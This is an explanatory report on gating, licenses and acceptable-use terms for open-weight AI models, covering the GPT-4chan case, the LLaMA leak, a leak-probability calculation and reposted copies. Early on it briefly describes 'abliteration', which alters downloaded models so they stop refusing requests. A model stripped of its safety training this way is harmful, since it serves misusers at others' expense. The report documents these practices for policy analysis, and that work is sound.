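# Gated release and acceptable-use terms for open-weight AI models: what use restrictions and research-only clauses accomplish

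## How open-weight models are released and what conditions are attached

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights outsiders can download and run on their own machines. Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI release models this way. According to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the market in 2025 were open-weight.

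Many open-weight models come with conditions. Users may have to fill in a form, agree not to share the weights, use them only for research, or avoid a list of prohibited uses. Some developers set these conditions to limit misuse, others to get a share of the revenue, and many for both reasons. Developers cannot see what happens to the weights once they are on someone else's computer, so the effect of a condition depends on who reads it, who passes the weights along, and who could enforce the terms.

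### Downloaded models and hosted models

The user downloads a checkpoint, a saved file of the weights, and loads it into separate software to run the model. The download page for Moonshot's Kimi K3 supplies the few lines of code needed to do this. Getting suitable hardware is often harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files total 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of release. Meta's Muse Spark has 816 billion weights and can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The smallest models in Google's Gemma 4 family run on phones.

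Someone who has a checkpoint can also change it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, usually far fewer than the original training used, to change its behavior. Compression stores each weight less precisely. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at the common precision of two bytes per weight, but the files Moonshot posts average between four and five bits per weight. Merging combines the weights of related models into a single new model, for instance by averaging them. The holder can then upload any of these results for others to download.

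People routinely download and modify open-weight models. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement reports over 400 million downloads of Gemma models and more than 100,000 variants. Some people modify open-weight models to undo the developer's safety training. One method, called "abliteration", alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 search results for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

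With hosted access, the weights stay on a company's servers, and users send requests to the model over the internet. Because every request passes through the company's systems, the company can log requests, refuse some of them and ban accounts. Anthropic, which offers its Claude models only as a hosted service, has said publicly that it banned and reported accounts after finding use that could support biological weapons development. A developer that has released its weights cannot do this for copies on other people's machines, because the requests never reach it.

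Many users are drawn to open-weight models because they can run them locally, where the developer cannot see their requests. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, describes keeping sensitive or regulated data away from third parties as a real benefit of local models, but notes that the company must then secure and monitor the system itself. A developer cannot let companies protect their trade secrets this way without also letting people who misuse the model hide their requests.

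People who lack the hardware to run an open-weight model can also rent access to it from a hosting company other than its developer. When the Kimi K3 weights came out, Willison found seven providers already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. These hosts can log usage and ban users, but Moonshot, the model's developer, can use those controls only through an agreement with the host.

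### The access form, the license, the use policy and the model card

A user may meet as many as four sets of terms on the way to a checkpoint, and they differ in legal weight.

Some developers use gated release, which requires users to complete an access form before they can download a model. Hugging Face's *Gated models* guide explains that users must share their username and email address, and that developers can add questions and tick-boxes to the form. Approval is automatic unless the developer chooses to review requests by hand. For the Llama models, Meta's *Hugging Face* instructions tell users to fill in their details, accept the license and wait for a review that can take a few days.

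The main legal document is the license, in which the developer grants rights to run, copy, modify and redistribute the model and sets conditions on those rights.

An acceptable-use policy lists purposes for which nobody may use the model. It is often a separate document that the license makes binding by reference. For example, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to obey the law and follow the policy. Under Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, accessing or using the model also counts as agreeing to the policy. As worded, the policy therefore covers someone who got the files from a friend and never clicked to accept any terms, though a court might treat that person differently from someone who signed up.

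The model card is the description that accompanies the files. It usually covers the model's design, test results and known weaknesses, and often includes a statement of intended use. This statement is advice, and a user who ignores it breaches nothing unless the license makes it a condition. Meta also distinguishes binding terms from advice in its answers to developers, where it writes that Llama is "subject to" the license and the acceptable-use policy, but that developers "should" take advantage of the best practices in a separate guide.

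The layers can overlap or conflict. A developer can write promises into the access form, such as the tick-box in Hugging Face's guide by which the user agrees to non-commercial use only. Another sample in the guide combines a gate that shuts out users in the European Union with the MIT license, which lets anyone use and redistribute the material. Under that license, a person who passes the gate may repost the files without it.

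### Open source and open weight

"Open source" has a stricter meaning in software than "downloadable", though people often use it for every downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition, which lists the requirements a license must meet. Point 5 rules out discrimination against persons or groups, and point 6 rules out discrimination against fields of endeavor. The free-software movement has a similar test in its four freedoms: to run software for any purpose, to study it, to redistribute it and to distribute modified versions (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*). A list of forbidden uses, even a sensible one, conflicts with the first of these freedoms.

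Meta promoted Llama as open source, but the Open Source Initiative disputed that label because of the license's restrictions. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected that the Llama 2 license limited commercial use for some users and restricted what the model could be used for. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* made the same objection to the Llama 3 licenses and added that Meta had since introduced further restrictions, including the exclusion of people in the European Union.

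The Initiative's deeper reason is that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Its example, reported in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, is the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, which ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. The Initiative pointed out that Meta's policy ruled out work on critical infrastructure and on controlled substances, where a language model might do a lot of good. This is a serious drawback of broad bans, but a much smaller one for a narrow ban, such as a ban on writing malware to attack other people's computers.

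Supporters of use restrictions focus on the harm AI can do. McDuff and colleagues, who built a tool for generating licenses with such restrictions, trace these licenses to concern over negligent and malicious uses of AI. They also cite PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, which prefers very open models but wants the license to exclude unethical use. Supporters and opponents disagree partly about terminology and partly about whether the bans stop enough bad uses to justify the good ones they rule out, which depends on how people behave once they have the model.

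Open source AI also requires more than an unrestricted license. Under the Initiative's separate definition for AI, from late 2024, a developer must release the code used to train and test the model and give detailed information about the training data. Few open-weight releases meet that standard. The G7 (2026) adopted a scale of terms, drafted with the Initiative's help, that classifies models by what is released and under what license. "Open Source AI" comes with training code and either the data or a full account of it. "Open Weights AI" comes with weights and the code to run them under an open source license. "Weights Available AI" comes with the same files under a license that restricts use. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* observes that many people use "open weight" more loosely, for any model they can host themselves, regardless of license. Llama is open-weight in that looser sense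 but counts as "Weights Available AI" under the G7's terms.

### The range of licenses

Gemma 4 is at the permissive end of the range. Google released it in 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open source license that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. Earlier Gemma models had a more restrictive license written by Google, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*.

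Llama 3.2, for example, is released under a use-restricted license. Users may build on the model and pass it on, but they must follow its acceptable-use policy. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) similarly permit copying and modification but forbid listed uses.

A research-only clause allows only research. The license for MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model, is slightly broader, since hobbyists can use the model too. According to BestHub, a site for software developers, it allows free use for non-commercial purposes such as personal research, learning and local experiments, but commercial use needs MiniMax's written permission. Users of McDuff and colleagues' license generator created 308 licenses in about 14 months and chose the research-only type most often.

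Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Very large products must also display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both requirements. The same two conditions apply to the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The K3 license lists no forbidden uses and imposes only a general duty to comply with the law. Llama 3.2's terms do spell out prohibited uses, although the G7's scale puts both models in the same restricted class.

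The share of models with restrictive licenses depends on which models are counted. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million model pages on Hugging Face and found a license on almost 650,000. They report RAIL-type licenses on 12.1% of models and open source licenses on 61.5%, which must be shares of the licensed models, since most pages had no license. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* covered 68 prominent models in 2026. Of the 40 that were not closed, half had open source licenses and half had restrictive ones. None met the G7's standard for open source AI. The two counts are not fully comparable, because RedMonk's restrictive half includes purely commercial limits like Moonshot's, but they suggest that restrictions are more common among leading models than among small projects.

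### Five effects a condition can have

A condition on a download can work in five ways:

- Prevention: the condition keeps a would-be misuser from getting the model or from using it for the harmful purpose.
- Deterrence: a person who could misuse the model decides against it for fear of the consequences.
- Traceability: the developer knows who has a copy.
- Sanction: someone is able to punish a breach, for example through a lawsuit or by closing an account.
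- Delay: the model, or a particular use of it, becomes widely available later than it otherwise would.

A company that hosts its own model can pursue all five, and it can correct a mistake by closing an account it has already approved. A condition on a download attaches to one person at the moment they tick the box or start to use the file, but it isn't tied to the file itself. The holder can make unlimited copies almost for free, every copy works as well as the first, and nobody can recall them.

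On Hugging Face, the developer of a gated model can block a user at any time and without notice, even after approving the user's request. The blocked user can no longer download the model from that page, but the files already on the user's disk still work. If the user gives those files to someone else, the recipient does not have to fill out the access form, and the developer has no record of that person.

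This weakens some of the five effects more than others. A gate can delay general access only until the first copy gets out, and it lets the developer trace only the people who came through it. A developer can sanction only offenders it can find and who have something to lose. Moonshot's revenue clause has an advantage here, because companies that sell access to a model have to advertise it. Graham and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed the $20 million threshold. But a private user with enough computing power can run the same weights without dealing with Moonshot.

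## What a click-through gate checks and records

A gate on Hugging Face confirms that the person downloading a model controls a particular account. Most developers rely on the user's word for almost everything else, including name, employer and reasons for wanting the model.

### From request to download

The developer turns on access requests in the model's settings, then adds a few lines to the top of the model card. These lines set the prompt, which states the terms, and any extra fields, which can be text boxes, checkboxes, dates, a list of countries or a drop-down menu.

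The user has to log in and make the request in a web browser. Automatic approval opens the files at once, while manual approval puts the request in a queue. Developers can also screen requests elsewhere, as Meta did on its own website for the first release of Llama 2.

An approved user can download the files in a browser or with a program that uses an access token, a string of characters that identifies the account. Hugging Face approves individuals, not organizations, but anyone who has a token can use it. A lab that stores one member's token on a shared server can let everyone on that server download the files.

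The developer can give access to users who did not request it, and most members of the developer's own organization have access by default. Organizations on a paid plan can also put a collection of models behind one gate. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, one approval then covers every model in the collection, including any added later. A developer who approved someone's plans for a weak model may therefore have approved the same person for a stronger one.

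The developer can export the access requests as a file that lists each user's account name, full name, email address and request status, with the times of the request and the decision. The file doesn't show whether an approved user ever downloaded the weights.

Developers can withdraw access in several ways, all of which stop only new downloads. Rejecting a user bars that user from asking again. Canceling an approval puts the request back in the queue. Resetting it makes the user accept the terms again and submit a new request, which helps when the terms have changed.

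### What the developer can verify

The items in a request differ in how much they prove:

| Item | Where it comes from | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The user logs in | Someone controls the account |
| Email address | The account's settings | Someone can read mail at that address, once they have confirmed it |
| Name, employer, job title, purpose | The user types or selects them | Nothing beyond the user's own statement |
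| Location | The connection's IP address | Where the connection appears to start, which a VPN can change |
| Training certificate | A link that the user supplies | A certificate exists, if a reviewer opens the link |

When a gate approves requests automatically, nobody checks the answers users type. AI2, a nonprofit research institute, gates WildGuard, a model that detects harmful requests to chatbots. According to AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard*, anyone who accepts the institute's guidelines and completes every field gets access automatically. One checkbox reads "I certify that the information I have provided is true and accurate", and this certification is the only check on the user's answers.

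A developer willing to do more work can ask for better evidence. The Mahmood Lab at Harvard, which makes AI models for pathology, requires an institutional email address. MahmoodLab's *Model Card for UNI* states that the lab will deny requests from personal addresses such as Gmail, as well as requests that abbreviate the user's name or describe the research too thinly. An institutional address shows that an applicant belongs to a university, hospital or company that the lab recognizes, but not what the applicant will do with the model. The requirement also shuts out independent researchers, however good their purpose. *My-Gated-Model*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face, asks for a research-ethics certificate with a link to verify it. The effort of completing a course may deter a casual misuser, though not a determined one.

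These checks matter most for tracing users. A developer that has confirmed users' institutional addresses knows whom to contact if a flaw turns up or a user appears to break the terms. If approval is automatic, the developer may be unable to tell the real names on its list from invented ones.

### What the terms ask of the user

A research-purpose declaration is a user's promise to limit how they use the model. On the WildGuard form, the user ticks "I agree to use this model for research purposes" under AI2's guidelines and describes the intended use in a text box. An honest company might then decide not to build the model into a product. If a user did so anyway, AI2 could point to the broken promise, although whether a click forms a contract is a separate legal question. The declaration is stricter than the model's license, Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

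The same form has a checkbox where the user acknowledges that the model "may contain or produce unfiltered, toxic, or harmful material". Ticking it commits the user to nothing. The warning can still be useful, because a researcher who would rather not read abuse can avoid the model, and a company can add a filter before customers see the output. It also shifts responsibility to the user, who is in a weaker position to complain after accepting it. But it gives no one a reason to refrain from misuse, and it may attract people who want a model that produces abuse.

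A non-sharing pledge is meant to control who gets the weights. Users of UNI, the pathology model, "agree not to distribute, publish or reproduce a copy of the model". A colleague in the same organization who wants to use it must register separately. If everyone complied, the lab would have a complete list of the people who hold the weights. The pledge may well deter a hospital researcher who depends on good relations with the lab, but one person who breaks it can put the files into circulation.

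The declaration and the pledge are the only terms that call for restraint, and the developer cannot see what the user does in either case. They can deter people who take promises seriously or fear exposure. They can prevent misuse only if the developer rejects someone because of their answers, which cannot happen when approval is automatic.

### How common gates are

Few of the models that people download have a gate. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. These 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads, and hired annotators checked each one for a gate. In 2025, gated models drew about 3.6% of downloads. Models that only required users to accept conditions drew 2.4%, and those that also required them to provide information drew 1.2%.

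Gates are a recent practice. The share of downloads from models with conditions to accept rounded to 0.0% in the years up to 2022, then rose to 1.0% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024 before falling to 2.4% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues describe gating as on the rise, despite the recent drop for this type of gate, because they compare 2025 with all the earlier years combined.

Gates are also rarer than use restrictions. In the same sample, models whose license has an acceptable-use policy drew 9.7% of downloads in 2025. Even if every gated model had such a policy, more than half of these downloads would not have required users to click to accept anything.

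The figures may miss some people who use a gated model through a copy, because the annotators recorded whether each model's own page had a gate. A download of a converted copy therefore counts as gated only if the copier added a gate. Groups that convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. One of the ten most downloaded models from the study's final year was a compressed version of Llama 3.2, and Meta gates the original Llama models.

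### Whether people read what they accept

Research on other kinds of online terms suggests that most people accept them unread. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those read at most a small part.

Those shoppers could buy without seeing the license. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) studied what happens when people do see the terms. They asked 543 university students to sign up for a social network the students did not know was fake. A quick-join option let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. The terms of service appeared on everyone's screen and would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at normal speed. The students spent an average of 51 seconds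 on them, and 93% agreed. The researchers had planted clauses that allowed data sharing with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and that demanded a first-born child as payment. By their analysis, 98% of the students missed these clauses.

Neither study looked at people downloading AI models, who may be more careful, particularly if they work for a company with lawyers. A gate's prompt is also much shorter than a full license and sits beside the button. Someone requesting UNI has a fair chance of noticing the ban on redistribution, because the lab states it in the prompt. AI2's guidelines are in a separate linked document, which the software study suggests very few people will open. A developer who cares most about one rule would do better to write it next to the checkbox.

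There is some evidence that promises affect behavior, though reading a promise does not guarantee keeping it. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, while a comparison group took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect.

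This gives some support to the pledges on a gate, but the experiment's conditions made the oath more likely to work. Participants took it just before the temptation and played for small sums. Someone who downloads a model may be tempted months later and have much more to gain, and someone who came to the page intending harm has already decided to break the terms. A well-worded pledge probably reduces careless or opportunistic breaches more than planned ones.

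### GPT-4chan: from warnings to a gate to a block

In 2022, Hugging Face had to decide how far it could rely on a gate for a model that many researchers considered harmful. The Gradient (2022) recounts how Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and antisemitic abuse. Bots running his model, GPT-4chan, posed as humans and wrote over 30,000 posts on the board within a few days. Kilcher released a video about the project on June 3. He also put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

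Hugging Face at first relied on warnings. In *Decision to Post*, on the model's discussion page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. Hugging Face's chief executive replied that he disapproved of the experiment but that the company would keep the model up if the model card and video warned clearly about its problems and the widget for trying the model on the web page stayed off. He argued that researchers could learn from the model, including about the limits of existing tests.

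Critics answered that the weights were a bigger problem than the widget, which produced only one reply at a time. Someone with the weights could generate abuse automatically and in bulk, as Kilcher had done. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, proposed borrowing the procedure for sensitive medical data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. One medical database also makes them pass an ethics course. Hugging Face was already working on a gating feature, which it rushed out and switched on for GPT-4chan.

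Hugging Face soon replaced the gate with a block on all downloads, and later made the block indefinite. In the thread *Conditions for availability*, a member of its staff explained that the company had found no license or gate that "would ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes". Kilcher had offered to accept warnings, registration or other conditions, though he thought some of the proposed wording would rule out legitimate experiments.

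By the time Hugging Face removed the model, users had downloaded it more than 1,400 times. Some had posted copies elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive, and one had published checksums so that others could verify their files. The block removed the most convenient source and withdrew the company's support, but people could still get the model. The same staff member wrote that the company should have asked Kilcher to delay the release. A gate from the first day could at least have recorded those downloads, and manual review might have prevented some of them.

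People disagreed about how much harm the release could do. Kilcher argued that anyone could produce similar abuse with GPT-J or other free models, and he challenged critics to name a concrete case of harm. The Gradient replied that he had saved would-be abusers the work of training a model, which is a real obstacle for someone who can program but knows little about AI. Both points have some force, because hate-speech bots were already possible and the release made them easier to build.

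Hugging Face also judged the gate by whether it could ensure that every user sticks to research, a standard no gate can meet. It decided that reducing the number of misusers was not enough for a model built from hate speech. A developer who only wants fewer misusers could reasonably choose a procedure like the one Oakden-Rayner proposed.

### Manual screening and the people it turns away

A developer that approves requests manually will sometimes refuse the wrong people. Public complaints about Meta's SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, which find and track objects in images and video, show how this happens. The SAM 3.1 form collects a name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and records the user's location from the IP address. It has no field for the intended use, so Meta can judge who applicants say they are and where they seem to be, but not what they plan to do.

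Several people who complained were at Chinese universities. A Shenzhen University student working on medical CT scans wrote in *Request for Manual Review of SAM3 Access* that Meta had rejected the student's request on July 30, 2026. Without the SAM 3 checkpoint, the student could not continue training and testing. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart described academic work on robots at the Harbin Institute of Technology. The US government placed that institute on an export-control list in 2020, which could explain the refusal.

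Other applicants did not know why they had been rejected. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001, an independent developer in China, reported being rejected without a stated reason. The developer then published a profile and a project page as evidence of identity and purpose, but could not submit a corrected form because Hugging Face bars rejected users from applying again. In *Request to reset rejected SAM3 access status*, wayflower, a Peking University undergraduate, had never knowingly applied and so had not stated an affiliation or a purpose. A user who applies by mistake and is rejected can be permanently locked out unless Meta resets the request.

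Applicants lose time when a decision is delayed, even if they aren't refused. In *Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*, chris16482, a company founder in Australia who wanted to test the model on 3D scans of buildings, was still waiting for an answer.

We can't tell from these posts how often Meta makes the wrong decision, because people complain when a company refuses them but seldom post when it lets them in. Meta's page for SAM 3.1 recorded 79,176 downloads in one month. Outsiders also can't confirm what the applicants say about themselves. Several promised to avoid surveillance and military uses, but someone planning such uses could promise the same.

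Some users believe that nationality or affiliation decides the outcome. On the SAM 3 discussion page at Hugging Face, one user wrote in a Chinese thread title that Chinese users get refused. Another claimed in a title to have won instant approval by switching affiliation to a US university. If that is true, the screening favored people willing to give a false answer over honest applicants at Chinese institutions. Meta's decisions can also be inconsistent for a single person. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reported that Meta refused them on Hugging Face but then gave them the model through its own website.

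A refusal does little to stop someone who is willing to look elsewhere. Æmotion Studio's *SAM 3.1*, also on Hugging Face, is an open mirror of the weights. The studio set it up so that users of its video tools would not each have to accept Meta's gated terms. According to the mirror's page, Meta's license still applies. The mirror recorded only 23 downloads in a month, but anyone Meta has turned away can get the same weights there without filling in a form. Mistaken refusals do the most harm to applicants who are seeking permission, such as the students who asked Meta to reconsider.

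## Why promises not to share a checkpoint fail

A promise not to share a checkpoint keeps it within an approved group only if every member keeps the promise. In 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to selected researchers, and about a week later anyone could download it. Later Llama models spread without anyone having to break a promise, because Meta's license lets users repost them.

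### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta began taking applications for LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Its gate was stricter than most today. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta promised to decide case by case and considered only academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research labs. Users also had to accept a noncommercial license. Approved users then received download links by email, according to the instructions in the original *LLaMA* code repository.

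A user of 4chan's technology board called "llamanon" leaked the weights by posting a torrent of them. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* dates the post to a Thursday, which would be March 2, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday, March 3. Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of the file to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed a change, called a pull request, to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub that would have added the torrent link beside the official application form, as a way to "save bandwidth".

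Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, soon made the weights easier to get. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn, he describes finding the personal link that Meta had sent to the leaker in the partly downloaded torrent. The link still worked, so Presser published a script that used it to download the files directly from Meta. Meta closed the link within two hours. Presser then took 90 minutes to put his own copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and changed the script to use that copy. The full set was 235 gigabytes, and he reports in his *llama-dl* notes that a server in Chicago downloaded it in 98 minutes.

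Meta responded with copyright takedown notices. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee osanseviero announced one such request and invited both sides to comment publicly. On March 20, a company acting for Meta wrote to GitHub about Presser's script. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asserted that most copies of his repository also infringed, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. This removed a convenient way to get the weights but did not affect the torrent, which Presser had already predicted "isn't going anywhere".

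Meta told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta also said it would not give up open research. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak predictable in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) and asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track the copies. According to VentureBeat, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment on the letter beyond restating the company's commitment to open science.

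Meta has never publicly named the leaker or announced a penalty, though it may well know who the leaker was. Presser expected Meta to identify the leaker by checking the link in the torrent against a list of the links it had sent out. If Meta did punish someone, it did so privately, which would do little to deter others.

The copies are still in use. The Hugging Face page *huggyllama/llama-7b* offers the smallest LLaMA model. It recorded 193,615 downloads in a month in early 2025, and the monthly figure was 189,033 in June 2026. The model card restricts the files to people who have already received Meta's approval and have either lost their copy or had trouble converting it. It seems unlikely that such people account for all of the nearly 200,000 monthly downloads of a model from 2023.

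Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". He argued that the general public still had little access, while any malicious actor who looked for the model could get it. In *Runaway LLaMA*, the education company DeepLearning.AI similarly expected conscientious researchers to obey the license and bad actors to ignore it. Presser thought the danger was small because misusing a language model takes talent, dedication and time.

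Some misuse of LLaMA would have happened even if the weights had never leaked. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how users prompted a chatbot to produce hate speech. The software engineer Alfredo Ortega had built the chatbot on LLaMA, which he said he had downloaded legitimately.

### The chance of at least one leak

A simple calculation shows why large groups are so hard to keep closed. Suppose that a developer approves N users and that each one leaks the checkpoint with probability p, independently of the others. A given user keeps the promise with probability 1 − p. All N users keep it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is

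1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table gives the result for three levels of trustworthiness.

| Chance that each user leaks | 20 users | 1,000 users | 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When p is small, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on p times N, the expected number of leakers. A developer who approves ten times as many people therefore keeps the same risk only if each person is one-tenth as likely to leak. If p is 1 in 1,000, a leak becomes more likely than not at 693 users.

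The values of p are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often approved users leak. LLaMA's leak within a week would be surprising if the expected number of leakers had been far below one, but Meta has not published how many people it approved, so we can't estimate p from that leak.

The calculation also assumes that all users are equally likely to leak. Real users differ, and for a given average probability, this makes a leak more likely. If 999 of 1,000 users would never leak and one certainly will, the average probability is 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a leak is 100%, compared with 63% if every user had that same probability. A developer who screens applicants should therefore worry more about the least trustworthy applicant than about the typical one.

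The independence assumption, by contrast, overstates the chance of a leak. Users may share a reason to leak or not to leak, such as a general belief that the developer will sue. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody would ever leak and an even chance that each of 1,000 users leaks with probability 2 in 1,000. The average is again 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a leak falls to 43%. A credible threat of punishment can reduce the risk in this way because it affects all users at once.

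N should count everyone who can access the checkpoint, not just the approved institutions. If a university lab stores the checkpoint on a shared server, anyone with access to that server can leak it, as can anyone who breaks in. Approving twenty institutions could easily give several hundred people access.

The risk also grows over time. If 100 users each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in any month, the chance of a leak is under 10% in the first month but about 70% over a year. A pledge is therefore better for protecting a model for a few weeks before a public release than for keeping it private indefinitely.

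A single leak is enough to make a checkpoint public, because anyone who downloads the files can share them again. If one researcher in a thousand posts the checkpoint, the public will have the model even if the other 999 keep their promises. When LLaMA leaked, Meta promptly closed the leaker's link, but Presser, who had never signed anything, replaced it the same night.

### Other leaks, and a small group that held

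The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked from a research release before LLaMA did. In August 2022 Stability AI gave researchers the weights shortly before a planned public release, and copies appeared on 4chan before that release took place on August 22. The leak did Stability AI little harm, since it was about to publish the weights anyway, but the restricted stage provided less time than planned to find and fix problems.

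Business customers can leak too, even though they have contracts and reputations to protect, because keeping the promise depends on their employees. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed on X that it was a compressed version of an old Mistral model. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer to which Mistral had given early access had leaked it.

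In 2019, a small group seems to have kept a promise not to share a model. OpenAI gave a handful of research organizations the largest version of its language model GPT-2 under a legal agreement while it delayed the public release. No leak became public before OpenAI released the weights that November. This fits the calculation, in which four recipients have a 0.4% chance of a leak if each leaks with probability 1 in 1,000. The partners also had little reason to break the agreement, since OpenAI had already published smaller versions and was considering releasing the largest.

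These cases don't show how often restricted releases fail, because only leaks attract attention. Other small groups may have kept checkpoints private without anyone outside hearing of them.

### Copies that the license allows

After the leak, LLaMA became popular with developers, who liked that it was free and good. Fortune (2024) reports that Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, then pushed for a wide release of Llama 2. Meta released it in July 2023 under a license that allowed commercial use and redistribution. Meta still gated its own downloads, but users no longer had to promise not to share the files.

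The license in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* grants every user the right to "use, reproduce, distribute, copy" and modify the model. Anyone who passes it on must include the license, keep a copyright notice and display the words "Built with Llama", but doesn't have to collect names, ask recipients to click on anything or report to Meta. A user can fill in Meta's form, download the files and post them on an open page the same day without breaching the license.

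People republish gated checkpoints almost immediately. The AI group Nous Research published a copy of Llama 2, *NousResearch/Llama-2-7b-hf* (2023), on July 18, the day Meta released the model. It published a copy of Llama 3.1, *NousResearch/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* (2024), on July 24, one day after Meta's release. The gate delayed open access to these models by a day at most.

Many third-party copies are modified versions of the original model. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning tools, compresses models so that they run on cheaper hardware. In January 2025, Unsloth's *Llama 3.1 Collection* showed 566,000 monthly downloads for a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight chat model and 72,700 for an uncompressed one. The difference suggests that many users want the smaller files and avoid the gate only incidentally.

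More recent counts from Hugging Face and individual model pages show originals and copies side by side. "Instruct" marks the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Posted by | Downloads in a month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta, with a gate | 1,566,554 | July 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compressed | hugging-quants | 117,000 | June 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compressed | Unsloth | 65,100 | June 2026 |
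| Llama 3 8B | Meta, with a gate | 547,000 | April 2025 |
| Llama 3 8B | Third party | 251,431 | August 2026 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Unsloth | 24,638 | September 2026 |

The closest comparison is for Llama 3 8B, where a single outside copy drew almost half as many downloads in August 2026 as Hugging Face had shown for Meta's original in April 2025. The counts are 16 months apart, so the true ratio could be quite different. They also include repeat downloads, such as those by an automated system that fetches a model every day. Still, the gated page remains very popular even though people can get the same weights elsewhere. Most users have no reason to avoid a form, and many probably trust the developer's page more than a stranger's.

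Some people who repost the weights try to preserve Meta's gate with a written request. On the card for one little-used copy of Llama 3.1 on Hugging Face, the uploader asks readers to seek approval on Meta's page before using the model. Compliance depends entirely on the reader's honesty, and Meta's license doesn't require this step.

If users may freely redistribute a model, gating downloads still gives Meta a partial list of users, but Meta cannot control who has the weights. A developer who wants that control must at least forbid redistribution, as Meta did with LLaMA, and even then a leak becomes more likely as more people receive the weights.

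In September 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the more open Apache 2.0 license. Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Anyone may repost that model as well.

### Tracing a leaked copy

If a developer could tell which user had leaked a checkpoint, more users might keep their promises. In the LLaMA case, Meta's best clue was the download link, which it had only because the leaker carelessly left it in the torrent. If every approved user had received identical files, the weights could not have identified the leaker.

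For Llama 2, Meta made the download links expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads, according to its instructions. A stranger who found an old link could no longer use it as Presser had, but the change didn't stop an approved user from passing on the files.

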